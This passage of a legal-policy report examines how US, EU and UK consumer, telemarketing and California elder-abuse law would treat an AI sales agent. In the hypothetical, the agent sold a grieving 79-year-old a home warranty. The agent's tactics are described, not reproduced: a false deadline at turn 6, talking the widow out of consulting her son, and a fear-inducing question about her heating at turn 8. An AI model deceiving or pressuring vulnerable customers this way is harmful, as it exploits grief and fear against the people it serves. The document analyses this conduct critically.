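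The FCC's October 2026 order deals mainly with withdrawing consent. Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) explains that callers previously had to accept any reasonable opt-out method. Since 25 November, a caller can insist on a particular method if it clearly discloses this in the call or text. The options are an automated voice or key-press system, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, and a website or telephone number. Someone who opts out of one marketing call withdraws consent to all of that caller's marketing robocalls.

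Under the September draft of the FCC's order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), sales calls with an artificial voice must still offer an automated opt-out by voice or key press. When a customer uses this opt-out, the existing rules require the system to add her number to the seller's do-not-call list and end the call immediately. If she withdraws consent another way, the seller has up to ten business days to comply.

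The automated opt-out comes close to giving consumers a way to stop a sales pitch, but opting out of calls isn't the same as declining to buy. If the warranty conversation had been a phone call, the widow's wish to ask her son at the weekend would not have triggered the opt-out. She would have had to remember, while talking about her furnace and her husband, that pressing a key would end the call. She could also have hung up, but she had an equivalent option in the chat, where she could have closed the window.

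### The cost of 10,000 unlawful calls

People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, and a court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. A campaign of 10,000 unlawful calls could therefore cost between $5 million and $15 million. At $5,340 per warranty, the company would have to sell to more than 9% of the people it called to bring in $5 million in gross revenue.

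These totals assume that everyone who received a call makes a claim, which usually requires a class action. In January 2024, for example, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged about 10,000 calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, but only three recipients sued, along with voting rights groups. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed awarding each recipient $7,500, and The Center Square reports that the district judge agreed. Only $1,500 of each award was for breaking the TCPA, so Kramer owed $4,500 under that act, compared with a theoretical maximum of about $15 million.

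The FCC separately fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for using an AI voice. Public fines for robocalls can also be hard to collect. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FCC can't sue to collect them itself, and that neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any of the penalties imposed during 2023. A warranty company with an office and a bank account would find it harder to avoid paying than a robocaller who has disappeared, and it probably faces more risk from a class action than from the FCC.

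### What the McLaughlin decision changed

In June 2025, the Supreme Court weakened FCC rulings like the one on AI voices. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls" for Private TCPA* notes that litigants had for years treated the FCC's interpretations as effectively controlling. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, the Court held 6–3 that district courts must interpret the statute themselves. They owe the FCC's view only "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025).

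A company can now argue in any private lawsuit that the FCC was wrong about AI voices. That argument looks weak, because a voice generated by software is artificial in the ordinary sense, and a court could reach the same result without relying on the FCC. The New Hampshire judgment does little to settle the point, because Kramer never appeared to defend himself and his message was a recording, which the act covers whether or not AI made it. An AI sales agent composes its sentences during the call, so a case against one would depend more heavily on whether its voice counts as "artificial".

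The written-consent requirement is more vulnerable because it comes from the FCC's rules, while the act mentions only "prior express consent". Mondaq's *TCPA Tracker March April 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court in Maryland has rejected that requirement. If other courts agree, a company might rely on a customer having told an employee "yes, call me", and the two sides could then disagree about what she said.

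Companies might also avoid the ban by having a person start the call. In October 2025, an Illinois court dismissed a claim about a recording that played after a live operator had begun the call, according to the law firm Burr & Forman. In January 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim about a text message with a video attached. The court held that the act regulates only the "manner in which a call is made or initiated", Mondaq reports.

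On that reasoning, an employee could greet the widow and transfer her to an AI agent a few seconds later without needing consent for an artificial voice. Under the FCC's 2024 ruling, having a live agent on the call doesn't avoid the act, but the ruling describes a person who uses an artificial voice to appear to be speaking. That is different from a handover, and after *McLaughlin* a court doesn't have to extend the ruling to cover one.

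### Text messages and chats

The warranty conversation was a typed chat, so the ban on artificial voices would not apply. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022) describes a case in which a man argued that a chatbot's texts had a metaphorical "voice" because they gave the impression that a person was responding. The court found the argument not frivolous but dismissed the claim. Another court dismissed federal claims over texts from an AI assistant called Amber, according to Midpage's *Trupia v. Bob Moore Enterprises*.

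Texts can still require consent if the sender uses an autodialer, equipment that stores or produces numbers using a random or sequential number generator. A company that messages people who asked for a quote is unlikely to need an autodialer. The company's position is also better if the customer writes first. TCPAWorld's *Delta Sticks the Landing* (2026) describes a court dismissing a claim by a man who had texted Delta, kept responding to its automated system and contacted it again nearly forty days later.

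In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that texts are not "telephone calls" for private lawsuits under the do-not-call provisions. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the ruling binds courts in only three states and doesn't affect claims about artificial voices. A company in those states now has a legal reason to prefer texting to calling, even though its agent could play on the same fears by text.

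### What a seller may say on the telephone

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, one of the rules the agency invoked against Air AI's own telephone sales, covers what is said on sales calls as well as consent. An outbound caller must promptly say who the seller is, that the call is to sell something, and what the product is. Before the customer pays, the seller must disclose the total cost, any material restrictions and any no-refund policy. The rule does not require the caller to reveal that it is a machine.

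The rule also prohibits false or misleading statements made to induce payment. If the agent had stated the false deadline at turn 6 by telephone, it would have broken this part of the rule, and the FTC could seek refunds and civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A vendor that substantially helps the seller is liable too if it knows about the violation or deliberately avoids knowing. This might cover a vendor that keeps supplying its agent after seeing it invent deadlines, whether or not the agent itself counts as deceptive sales material.

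Two provisions concern pressure more directly. One bans repeated or continuous calls or conversations intended to annoy, abuse or harass the person called. The intention here is to sell, and two more attempts after a refusal in one conversation would probably not qualify anyway. The ban better fits an agent that calls a reluctant customer every evening.

The other provision bans threats, intimidation and profane or obscene language. Under the FTC's compliance guide, intimidation includes putting undue pressure on a consumer or questioning her intelligence, honesty, reliability or concern for her family. In turn 8, the agent asks a frightened widow what she would do if the heat failed tonight, which could count as undue pressure under the guide. But the guide isn't law, and because the provision lists intimidation between threats and obscenity, a court might require something harsher than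 that question.

The rule exempts most calls that customers make, including calls that no solicitation prompted and most calls in response to general advertising. Calls in response to advertising for certain products, such as business opportunities and debt relief, aren't exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover upselling, so the rule would apply if the widow called to pay for a repair and the agent then offered her a warranty.

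| How the conversation starts | Consent to an artificial voice | Telemarketing Sales Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer opens a text chat on the company's website | Not needed | Does not apply |
| The buyer phones after seeing an advertisement, and an AI agent answers | Not needed | Usually applies only to upselling |
| An AI agent phones the buyer | Needed, and in writing under the FCC's rules | Applies |
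| An employee phones the buyer and transfers her to an AI agent | Uncertain | Applies |

The exemption made more sense when people who called a company had decided to buy something and spoke to a person who wanted to get through the queue. An AI agent has time to turn every enquiry into a sales pitch. Consumers can sue to enforce the rule only if they have lost more than $50,000, so the widow would have to hope that the FTC or her state's attorney general took up the case.

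### State laws on revealing a bot

Several states require sellers to disclose, in some circumstances, that a buyer is dealing with a machine. California passed its law in 2018, before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. Utah passed its law in 2024 and narrowed it a year later, and Maine followed in 2025.

| State | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Anyone who uses a bot online to encourage a purchase from a person in the state | An intent to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication | Up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law |
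| Utah | Suppliers that use generative AI in consumer transactions, by text or voice | A clear question from the consumer about whether they are dealing with a human or AI; stricter rules apply to some high-risk services in licensed occupations | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | Anyone who uses a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with a consumer | Use that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human | Up to $1,000 per violation, and consumers can sue |

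California's law is the easiest to avoid. Even if a company named its chatbot Emily and never disclosed that it was a bot, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company intended both to hide this and to deceive people about the content of the conversation. The law covers websites and apps, so it probably doesn't apply to ordinary telephone calls. A separate California law requires some prerecorded calls to disclose that they use an AI-generated voice, but a live conversation with an AI agent may not count as prerecorded.

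In Utah, the seller would have had to tell the widow that the agent was a machine only if she asked. She never asks, and someone who takes the agent for a person has no reason to. Under another Utah provision, which other states could usefully copy, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer laws can't defend itself by blaming the AI for the statement or act.

Maine's test fits the warranty conversation best because it applies even if the buyer never asks whether the seller is a machine and the seller doesn't intend to deceive. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) require a "clear and conspicuous" notice whenever a reasonable consumer might otherwise be misled. The agent's condolences at turn 4 could matter, since people expect sympathy to come from a person. Verrill (2025) advises giving the notice at the start of an outbound call. The penalties in the table,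 also from Verrill, are modest for one chat but could reach $10 million for 10,000 customers.

### A lawful call with the same pressure

Suppose the warranty company follows all of these rules and calls the widow. She ticked the box on its quote form last spring. The agent opens by saying it is an AI assistant selling home warranties for the company and tells her which key to press to stop the calls. It states the total price, and the company has removed the false deadline.

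The consent rules and state disclosure laws do not prohibit the agent from praising her strength after she mentions her husband's death or, when she says she wants to ask her son, from asking what she would do if the heat failed tonight. Knowing that the caller is a machine might make her more sceptical, but the experiments on labels suggest that she could easily give in anyway. Of the telephone rules, only the ban on intimidation provides much basis for challenging turn 8.

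If the company had called her without consent, she could claim $500 under the TCPA even if the agent had been polite and she had bought nothing. Because she signed the consent form, the TCPA gives her no damages for turn 8, even if it cost her $5,340.

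## US elder protection law and undue influence

If the widow in the warranty conversation lives in California, state law may give her a claim over turn 8, where the agent asks what she would do if the heat failed tonight. Laws throughout the United States prohibit the financial exploitation of older people. They mostly target relatives, carers and swindlers, but California's law also covers companies and lets an older customer sue them herself.

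### Financial abuse of an elder

California counts residents aged 65 or over as elders. Under *CA Welf and Inst Code Section 15610.30* (Public.Law), a "person or entity" commits financial abuse by taking, obtaining or keeping an elder's property, or helping to do so, for a wrongful use, with intent to defraud, or by undue influence. The law covers property an elder loses "by means of an agreement", so a seller can't defeat the claim simply by showing that the buyer agreed to pay.

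She wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company wished her harm. According to the law firm ECJ's *Misconceptions About the California Financial Elder Abuse Act*, legislators dropped a "bad faith" requirement in 2008, and it is now enough that the company knew or should have known its conduct was likely to harm the elder. The false deadline at turn 6 could meet that test, since a company should expect that rushing frightened customers with a lie will harm some of them. Turn 8 contains no lie, so a claim based on it would depend mainly on undue influence.

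Established companies face this kind of lawsuit. Counsel Stack's *California § 15610.30* lists related cases against life insurers, banks and Trump University, though it doesn't show who won.

### The four factors of undue influence

Before 2014, proving undue influence often meant proving that someone had abused a confidential relationship, as Lake County News' *Estate planning financial elder abuse and undue influence* explains. A short chat with a stranger's sales software would usually have failed that test. The current definition, from the California Legislature's *AB 140* (2013), has four factors. They closely match the themes that a 2010 study found repeatedly in legal and social services writing on undue influence: the victim's characteristics, the influencer's power, the tactics and the unfairness of the outcome. Quinn and Heisler (2019) summarise that study for adult protective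 services staff in *Undue Influence*.

The California statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". A court must consider four factors, but a plaintiff doesn't have to prove every one.

Her case is strongest on vulnerability. The statute's examples include age, emotional distress and isolation, and she disclosed all three at turn 3. Grief is a form of emotional distress, so the dispute over situational vulnerability that the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would settle doesn't arise under California law. The company could reply that a woman who can phone her son isn't isolated, but it would have trouble denying her age or emotional distress.

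Apparent authority is harder to show. The statute's examples are fiduciaries, relatives, carers, health and legal professionals, spiritual advisers and experts. An AI sales agent can't be a relative or a licensed professional, but the word "apparent" makes the victim's impression important, and software can easily seem expert. The agent has the warranty details, answers at once and never sounds unsure. A woman whose husband always looked after the furnace might take the agent's question at turn 8 as a professional's warning.

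The company would say that an assistant on a warranty seller's website is obviously there to sell warranties, and that knowing a product well gives a seller no authority over the customer. That defense is good for a ten-turn chat, but it would be weaker for an agent that called itself a home safety adviser, or for a companion device that an older person talks to all day. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes one such device, ElliQ, which New York's Office for the Aging gave to more than 800 people to relieve loneliness, and which they used over 30 times a day. The committee doesn't mention ElliQ selling anything, but if a device like that recommended a warranty, its owner might well treat the recommendation as a friend's advice.

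The tactics in the statute include affection, intimidation, haste, claims of expertise, and control over the victim's contact with other people. Haste is the best match because the agent rushes the widow at turns 6 and 10, which counts even if the deadline is real. Turn 8 comes close to intimidation, although the agent threatens nothing. The single compliment at turn 4 shows slight affection. The agent doesn't prevent her from calling her son, but it gives her reasons not to wait for him.

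An older case, *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), describes excessive pressure in more detail. School officials visited a teacher who had just been arrested and hadn't slept for 40 hours, and got him to resign. A California appeals court let him argue that they had overpowered his will. The court's list of warning signs includes an insistent demand to finish at once, extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay, and the absence of outside advisers. The widow could point to all three between turns 6 and 10, but not to others on the list, such as several persuaders working on one person. Quinn and Heisler note that contract disputes still use the pre-2014 definition, so *Odorizzi* would matter most if she asked a court to cancel the warranty.

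Persistence alone probably won't prove undue influence. RMO Lawyers' *Undue Influence Examples and Elements Under California Law* describes an adult child who keeps asking an elderly parent for the family beach house, which the firm considers annoying but not undue influence. The widow would do better to stress how the agent used her fear to reopen a decision she had already made.

The fairness of the result may decide the case. A court can consider the economic consequences for the victim, how what she paid compares with what she received, how far the outcome departs from her earlier intentions, and whether it suits the length and nature of the relationship. The buyer had meant to wait for the weekend but took on a five-year commitment after one chat. But the warranty is genuine, and she paid the same price as everyone else. If the furnace dies in January and the company pays $6,000 for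 a new one, she will have saved money by buying it.

California's undue influence statute leaves a gap that EU and UK law don't, because it requires an unfair result. If a court judged fairness by how things turned out, two widows could buy the same furnace warranty after receiving identical messages, and only the one whose furnace never broke down would have a good claim. It would make more sense to judge the bargain as it stood on the day the buyer paid. Even then, a company that used the same tactics to sell a good warranty would have a decent defence. The statute also says that an unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence.

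### Whose knowledge counts

Only a person or an entity can commit financial abuse, and software is neither, so the company has to be the influencer, with the agent as its means of persuasion. In California, the evidence on vulnerability can include whether the influencer "knew or should have known" about it. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive refers to a misfortune of which the trader "is aware", so a company can argue that nobody had read the chat. That argument is much weaker in California, because a company that invites customers to confide in its agent, and has the agent act on what they write, should know that some of them will mention a death. The repeated question at turn 5 helps the widow's case less, since it may not have been a sign of confusion.

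Suppose instead that the agent learned in training to push harder on people who write the way she does, and nobody noticed. The company could say it had no way of knowing, but her lawyer would reply that a few weeks of testing with simulated widows would have revealed the pattern. In California, the failure to investigate could become part of the case against the company, whereas under the stricter reading of EU law, a company is safest if it never investigates what its agent has learned.

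The vendor's liability, by contrast, may depend on what it actually knew. The statute covers anyone who assists in financial abuse, but in *Das v. Bank of America* (2010) a California appeals court held that a bank had assisted only if it knew about the wrongdoing behind a customer's transfers. If courts applied the same rule to vendors, one that had seen its agent exploit grief for other clients would risk liability. Vendors would again have an incentive not to check how their agents behave, because one that had never looked would be much safer.

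### Extra damages and penalties

An elder who proves financial abuse can recover her losses, and the court must order the defendant to pay her reasonable legal fees. With $5,340 at stake, the fee award may matter more than any multiplier of damages, because few lawyers could otherwise afford to take the case.

California and Florida also increase some awards and penalties when the victim is older.

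| Law | Who can use it | Extra amount for an older victim | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code 1780 | The buyer | Up to $5,000 | She must have suffered substantial physical, emotional or economic damage |
| California Civil Code 3345 | The buyer or a public authority | Up to three times the award | Covers only awards meant to punish or deter |
| California's unfair competition law | Prosecutors | Up to $2,500 per violation, on top of the usual $2,500 | Depends on a breach of that law |
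| Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Public enforcement authorities | A maximum of $15,000 per violation instead of $10,000 | The violation must be wilful |

The $5,000 award comes from California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, so it is available only if the Act covers home warranties. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1780* also requires at least one of the factors from section 3345. One factor, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1730 (Davies)*, concerns what the defendant knew or should have known about its conduct. That factor would be easier to prove if an agent kept pressing a customer after she gave her age as 79.

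Triple damages would probably help the widow less than they seem to. In *Clark v. Superior Court* (2010), a case against an insurer, the California Supreme Court unanimously held that section 3345 multiplies only remedies that resemble a penalty, according to Gordon Rees' *Clark v. Superior Court*. Private claims under the unfair competition law lead to restitution and injunctions, as the California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws* confirms. If the widow sued under that law and got her $5,340 back, the court could not triple it to $16,020, because restitution is not a penalty.

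Prosecutors have more options. Daily Journal's *Treble damages available to veterans* describes California's additional $2,500 penalty for each violation against an older or disabled person. If a company used the false deadline on 200 older customers and each chat counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would rise from $500,000 to $1 million in California and from $2 million to $3 million in Florida. Florida's higher penalty applies from age 60, so it would cover some buyers who are too young for California's.

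Higher penalties apply only to conduct that is already unlawful. If a Florida prosecutor couldn't show that turn 8 was unfair or deceptive, the buyer's age of 79 wouldn't help the case.

### Who has to report, and who can step in

A lawsuit comes after the exploitation, if at all, but states also try to catch exploitation early through adult protective services, the public agencies that investigate suspected abuse of older and dependent adults. According to Quinn and Heisler, staff at these agencies are likely to see undue influence before most other professionals do. The 2010 study called for a screening tool to help them recognise it.

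In California, carers, health practitioners, clergy and some public employees are mandated reporters, who must report anything they come across at work that reasonably appears to be financial abuse, according to USLegal's *Elder Law Abuse Law and Legal Definition*. Other people may report it but don't have to, as the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 40* (2011) explains. The widow's son could call the agency, but an employee of the warranty company who read the chat wouldn't have to.

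Staff at banks, brokers and investment advisers must also report suspected financial abuse of elders. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, allows a firm that reasonably suspects exploitation to hold a payment for 15 business days, and for longer if the firm's review supports the suspicion. The firm can also call a trusted contact whom the customer named in advance.

These duties work best when someone does something odd in front of a person who knows them, such as asking a bank teller to wire $60,000 to a stranger. The widow's purchase would appear as an $89 card payment to a real company, much like a gas bill. Nobody at the bank would see the chat, the two refusals or the 59 payments still to come.

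If someone did report the sale, adult protective services could visit her and offer help, which she could decline, but it couldn't cancel the contract. In an emergency, a police officer and a supervisor at the agency can sign a declaration under Public.Law's *CA Prob Code Section 2951* and send it to the public guardian, a county official who can then take temporary control of the older person's property. That could save the house of someone who is sending her savings to a swindler, but it would be far too drastic a response to the sale of a home warranty.

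### What the loss figures measure

The FTC told Congress that reported fraud losses among Americans aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024. Because most victims never report, the agency estimated the true losses for 2024 at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. Reported losses rose to $3 billion in 2025, according to Rijo's *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (2026). Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) gives a range of $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion for the true losses that year.

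The ranges are so wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the largest losses go unreported. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Among older people who reported a loss in 2025, the 6% who had lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money reported lost.

These figures all measure fraud, not pressure by lawful sellers. The widow received the product she paid for at the price she saw, so she would have little reason to report fraud. A fivefold rise in reported losses is not evidence either way about whether AI sales agents pressure older buyers.

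Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, points out that the FTC's latest report has no data on scams that use AI. The Senate Aging Committee cites $893 million in losses from AI-enabled scams across all ages in 2025, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in reported cybercrime losses. That estimate is probably too low because victims often can't tell whether software wrote the message that fooled them.

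In a 2025 experiment by Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen, about 11% of 108 older volunteers fell for scam emails written by AI. That is a worrying rate for messages that cost almost nothing to send, but clicking on a link in an email is very different from agreeing to a five-year contract.

The Senate committee's recommendations include a national strategy against scams, a single website for reporting them, and a ban on copying people's voices without consent. None of these would change what a real company's agent may say about a real warranty. The committee also repeats the FTC's advice that older people talk to someone they trust before sending money to an unknown party. At turn 7, the widow tries to do roughly that, and the agent talks her out of it.

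One group of FTC cases is closer to ordinary selling. The FTC's report to Congress (2025) describes its settlement with Aqua Finance, a lender whose dealers sold water treatment systems door to door on credit, often to older people. The company agreed to $20 million in refunds and $23.6 million in debt forgiveness, and must monitor its dealers closely. Buyers did receive the systems. But the FTC's case was about false claims over the financing, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from sales pressure at the door.

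### Age as a stand-in for vulnerability

A serious objection to all of these laws is that age is a poor guide to who needs protection. The FTC has repeatedly found that older adults report losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger adults. They may be better at spotting scams, or more willing to report one that failed. A House committee report found that younger adults are victims at nearly twice the rate of older people, according to FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*. Novak notes that older people are also less likely to report losing money to online shopping fraud, the category closest to buying something on a website.

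When older people lose money, they tend to lose more. AARP's *New FBI Report* puts their reported internet crime losses in 2025 at $7.7 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties. The median loss reported to the FTC by people aged 80 and over was $2,000. This is partly because older people have more to take, since baby boomers hold about half of US wealth. But they were also 324% more likely than younger people to report losing money to fake tech support, which relies on fear of a sudden breakdown and trust in a stranger who claims to understand the machine. Turn 8 also exploits the fear of a breakdown, but that doesn't establish that older customers are more likely to give in to it.

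Elder protection laws can also lead companies to discriminate. A company worried about elder abuse claims could refuse to sell to anyone over 75, or insist on a relative's approval. Many people that age manage their own affairs and would find this insulting and inconvenient. A blanket refusal might also violate California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bans arbitrary discrimination by businesses and may cover some age-based policies.

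The objection has less force against the undue influence test, where age is only one kind of evidence. A 79-year-old retired judge who haggled cheerfully with the agent couldn't prove she was vulnerable by her age alone. But age still decides who can use the elder abuse law. A newly widowed woman of 60 could be as frightened by the same conversation as an older buyer, but she would have to qualify as a dependent adult, which requires physical or mental limitations that restrict her daily life or her ability to protect her rights. Grief alone probably wouldn't be enough. She could still try to cancel the contract for undue influence, which an adult of any age can claim.

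Penalties that depend on the victim's group can produce odder results. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3345* covers veterans as well as older and disabled people, so a court could triple a penalty when the victim is a 50-year-old veteran but not when the victim is a bereaved civilian of the same age. Florida's criminal law on exploiting the elderly is more precise, requiring the victim to be at least 60 and to have an infirmity that impairs their ability to look after or protect themselves. This excludes healthy and wealthy people who were merely unlucky, but it would probably exclude the widow too, and victims who qualify have to let a court examine their decline.

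Age seems a reasonable basis for increasing the penalty for a proven violation, because it is easy to verify and using it this way doesn't cost older people access to anything. It is a bad basis for deciding whom to serve. When a deployer's agent learns that a customer is 79, the elder abuse law gives the deployer a reason to press her less or to turn her away, since either can lower its legal risk.

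## What the regimes share and why individual pressure is hard to prove

What someone would have to prove about the warranty conversation depends heavily on where the widow lives.

| Regime | Who is liable | What counts as pressure | How it defines vulnerability | Whether the seller's knowledge matters | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU unfair practices directive (UCPD) | The trader and anyone acting on its behalf | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs free choice | Infirmity, age or credulity, and possibly circumstances | Yes, for exploiting a misfortune | In coordinated cases, a ceiling of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
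| EU AI Act | Vendor and deployer | Manipulation, or exploiting a vulnerability, if significant harm is likely | Age, disability, or social or economic situation | No | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | The trader | The directive's tests, plus manipulative online interfaces | Adds grave misfortunes to the directive's list | Probably, for exploiting a misfortune; no, for interfaces | 6% of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases |
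| UK 2024 Act | The trader and, in criminal cases, a vendor that caused the offence | Harassment, coercion or undue influence likely to change a decision | Includes a person's circumstances | Awareness doesn't, but what the trader could foresee can | 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher; two years in prison |
| US FTC Act | The seller, and suppliers of the means to deceive | No separate category; it must be deceptive or unfair | No list; the FTC considers the group a practice targets or affects | Not for a breach, but it can affect refunds | Generally no fine for a first offence |
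| US telephone rules | The seller or caller, and vendors that knowingly help | Intimidation, or repeated calls meant to harass | No definition | It raises damages and can make a vendor liable | $1,500 per call without consent; over $50,000 per breach of the sales rules |
| California elder law | Anyone who takes the property or knowingly helps | Excessive persuasion that overcomes free will and has an unfair result | Age 65 or over, then distress, isolation and other evidence | Yes, including what the seller should have known | The buyer's losses and legal fees; up to $5,000 per violation in public cases |

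A company can't avoid liability under any of these regimes by blaming its software, and every general consumer law in the table prohibits the false deadline at turn 6. Most of the regimes also judge a message by its likely effect on a typical person, so a regulator doesn't have to prove what the widow was thinking. California's elder law is the main exception, because a claim under it depends on how the seller overcame this particular buyer's will and whether she got a fair deal.

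The regimes differ most over turn 8, the frightening question that contains no lie. The UK combines one of the easiest tests with a large fine. Under US federal law, the FTC would have to fit the message into a general ban on unfairness, and it generally couldn't impose a fine the first time. A company that never reads its chats has its best defence under the current EU directive and a much weaker one in the UK or California.

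A large maximum fine deters a company only if it expects someone to find the chats. Suppose a UK company with a turnover of £50 million earns an extra £200,000 a year by pressuring reluctant buyers. The CMA could fine it at most £5 million, so the expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of a fine in any given year is above 4%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so in practice the chance would have to be higher.

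### Evidence that the seller holds

In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that giving wrong information to a single customer could be an unfair commercial practice, so one chat can be enough to break EU law. If the widow took a screenshot of turn 8, a regulator could use it as evidence. But the company would probably say the message was a one-off, and the regulator would need other customers' chats to show otherwise.

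The company holds those chats. Data protection law in the EU and the UK lets the widow ask for a copy of her own data, which should include her conversation. That right doesn't cover the agent's instructions, its sales target or anyone else's messages. If the company deletes transcripts after 90 days, which privacy law may encourage, a request in the fourth month won't produce a transcript.

Even whether a buyer spoke to an AI can be in dispute. *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls* (Levine, 2026) describes a Washington man who says an artificial voice called "Lisa" phoned him in November 2022. He points to unnatural pauses and questions repeated word for word. A lawyer for the company that called him admits the calls but denies that the voice was artificial. The man sued in November 2026, four years after the calls, when a company with an ordinary deletion policy might have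 no recordings left.

### Buyers who don't complain

Regulators find many of their cases through complaints. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) says that many of its fraud cases start from or rely on a database of consumer reports that more than 2,000 US law enforcement agencies and officials can search. A buyer who doesn't realise that the agent pressured her won't report it, so her case won't appear in the database.

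If an agent pressured 1,000 people into buying, and they complained as often as victims of mass-market fraud, about 48 would contact a public body or a Better Business Bureau. The number would probably be lower, since these buyers weren't defrauded. Many who complained would describe the problem as an expensive warranty and never mention the chat. The FTC's database took in 3 million fraud reports in 2025, so a few dozen complaints about a warranty company would be easy to miss.

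### Group claims and arbitration

A single buyer's claim is usually too small to attract a lawyer, so it matters whether buyers can sue together. US courts generally allow a class action for damages only if the buyers' shared questions outweigh their individual ones. A false deadline sent to everyone is an easy case. The message in turn 8 is a harder case because the agent wrote it for one woman.

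In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue the retailer together over pay and promotion, largely because individual managers had made the decisions. A company could similarly argue that its agent treats each customer differently. The buyers could reasonably reply that one model with one set of instructions wrote all the messages, so they share the question of what the agent does when a bereaved customer says no. But resolving that question wouldn't establish how frightened each buyer was, whether she would have bought the warranty anyway, or what it was worth to her.

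Similar problems arise in Europe. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim that sought damages for more than 4 million iPhone users without trying to prove harm to each one. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money. Such an order would suit turn 8 fairly well, though it wouldn't get the widow a refund.

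A group claim about consent to a call is much easier to bring. According to Levine, the proposed national class in the Washington case is everyone whose home number received such a call over roughly four years. The lawyers would mainly need call logs and proof that the voice was artificial, and the damages per call are fixed. This is probably why private lawyers sue over AI sales calls that lacked consent and not over what the agents said.

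US companies can also block group claims through arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private adjudicator. Since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), they can usually enforce clauses that require each customer to bring a claim alone. The proceedings are often confidential, so the next buyer's lawyer may never hear of them. Customers can respond by filing thousands of individual claims at once, for which the company must pay the arbitration fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after about 75,000 such claims.

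These clauses matter less elsewhere. UK law treats them as unfair for consumer claims of up to £5,000, and EU rules on unfair terms make them hard to enforce against consumers. They don't stop a regulator in any of these places from suing, because the regulator never agreed to the contract.

### Small agencies and foreign sellers

Because private claims face so many obstacles, enforcement depends heavily on public agencies, which have few staff for the number of companies they watch. For the 2026 fiscal year, the FTC asked Congress for about $384 million and 1,100 staff, who also handle mergers and monopolies. It brought 40 actions over fraudulent schemes and similar problems in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 75,000 fraud reports, though this ratio exaggerates the gap because one action can cover thousands of reports. The CMA opened investigations into 14 businesses in the first year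 of its new powers, according to Cochrane. An agency that can bring only a few dozen cases will sensibly choose a case about a hidden fee that millions of people paid over one about a single frightening question.

Sellers abroad are even harder to investigate. The FTC says its investigators may have to hire foreign lawyers and ask a foreign court for evidence, which the court can refuse. Some countries don't allow any evidence-gathering before a complaint is filed. That would be a serious obstacle here, because the FTC would need the transcripts to decide whether it had a complaint to file. Many countries also refuse to enforce judgments that include civil penalties. The agency has brought roughly 150 cross-border actions in two decades.

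The FTC has responded by pursuing companies within its reach that help foreign fraudsters. In 2025, for example, it settled with Paddle, a payment processor that had allegedly served tech support scammers in Cyprus. A foreign company using an AI sales agent may similarly depend on an American model, telephone carrier or payment processor. But a processor has much less reason to suspect a company that sells real warranties, and a law against helping fraud may not cover processing that company's payments.

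### Demands, sweeps and test purchases

Regulators' best tool is the power to compel disclosure, because no other tool shows what an agent said to real customers. The CMA sent 46 information notices in its first year under the new regime, as Cochrane reports, and the FTC has a similar power. A regulator could demand from the warranty company every version of the agent's instructions, its sales targets, all chats in which a customer refused at least once, and any cancellations that followed.

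It is hard to know which company to ask. The FTC can order companies to report on their practices even without suspecting them of anything. In September 2025, it used this power to question seven companies about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement. A similar order to the main vendors of AI sales agents would reveal more than waiting for complaints.

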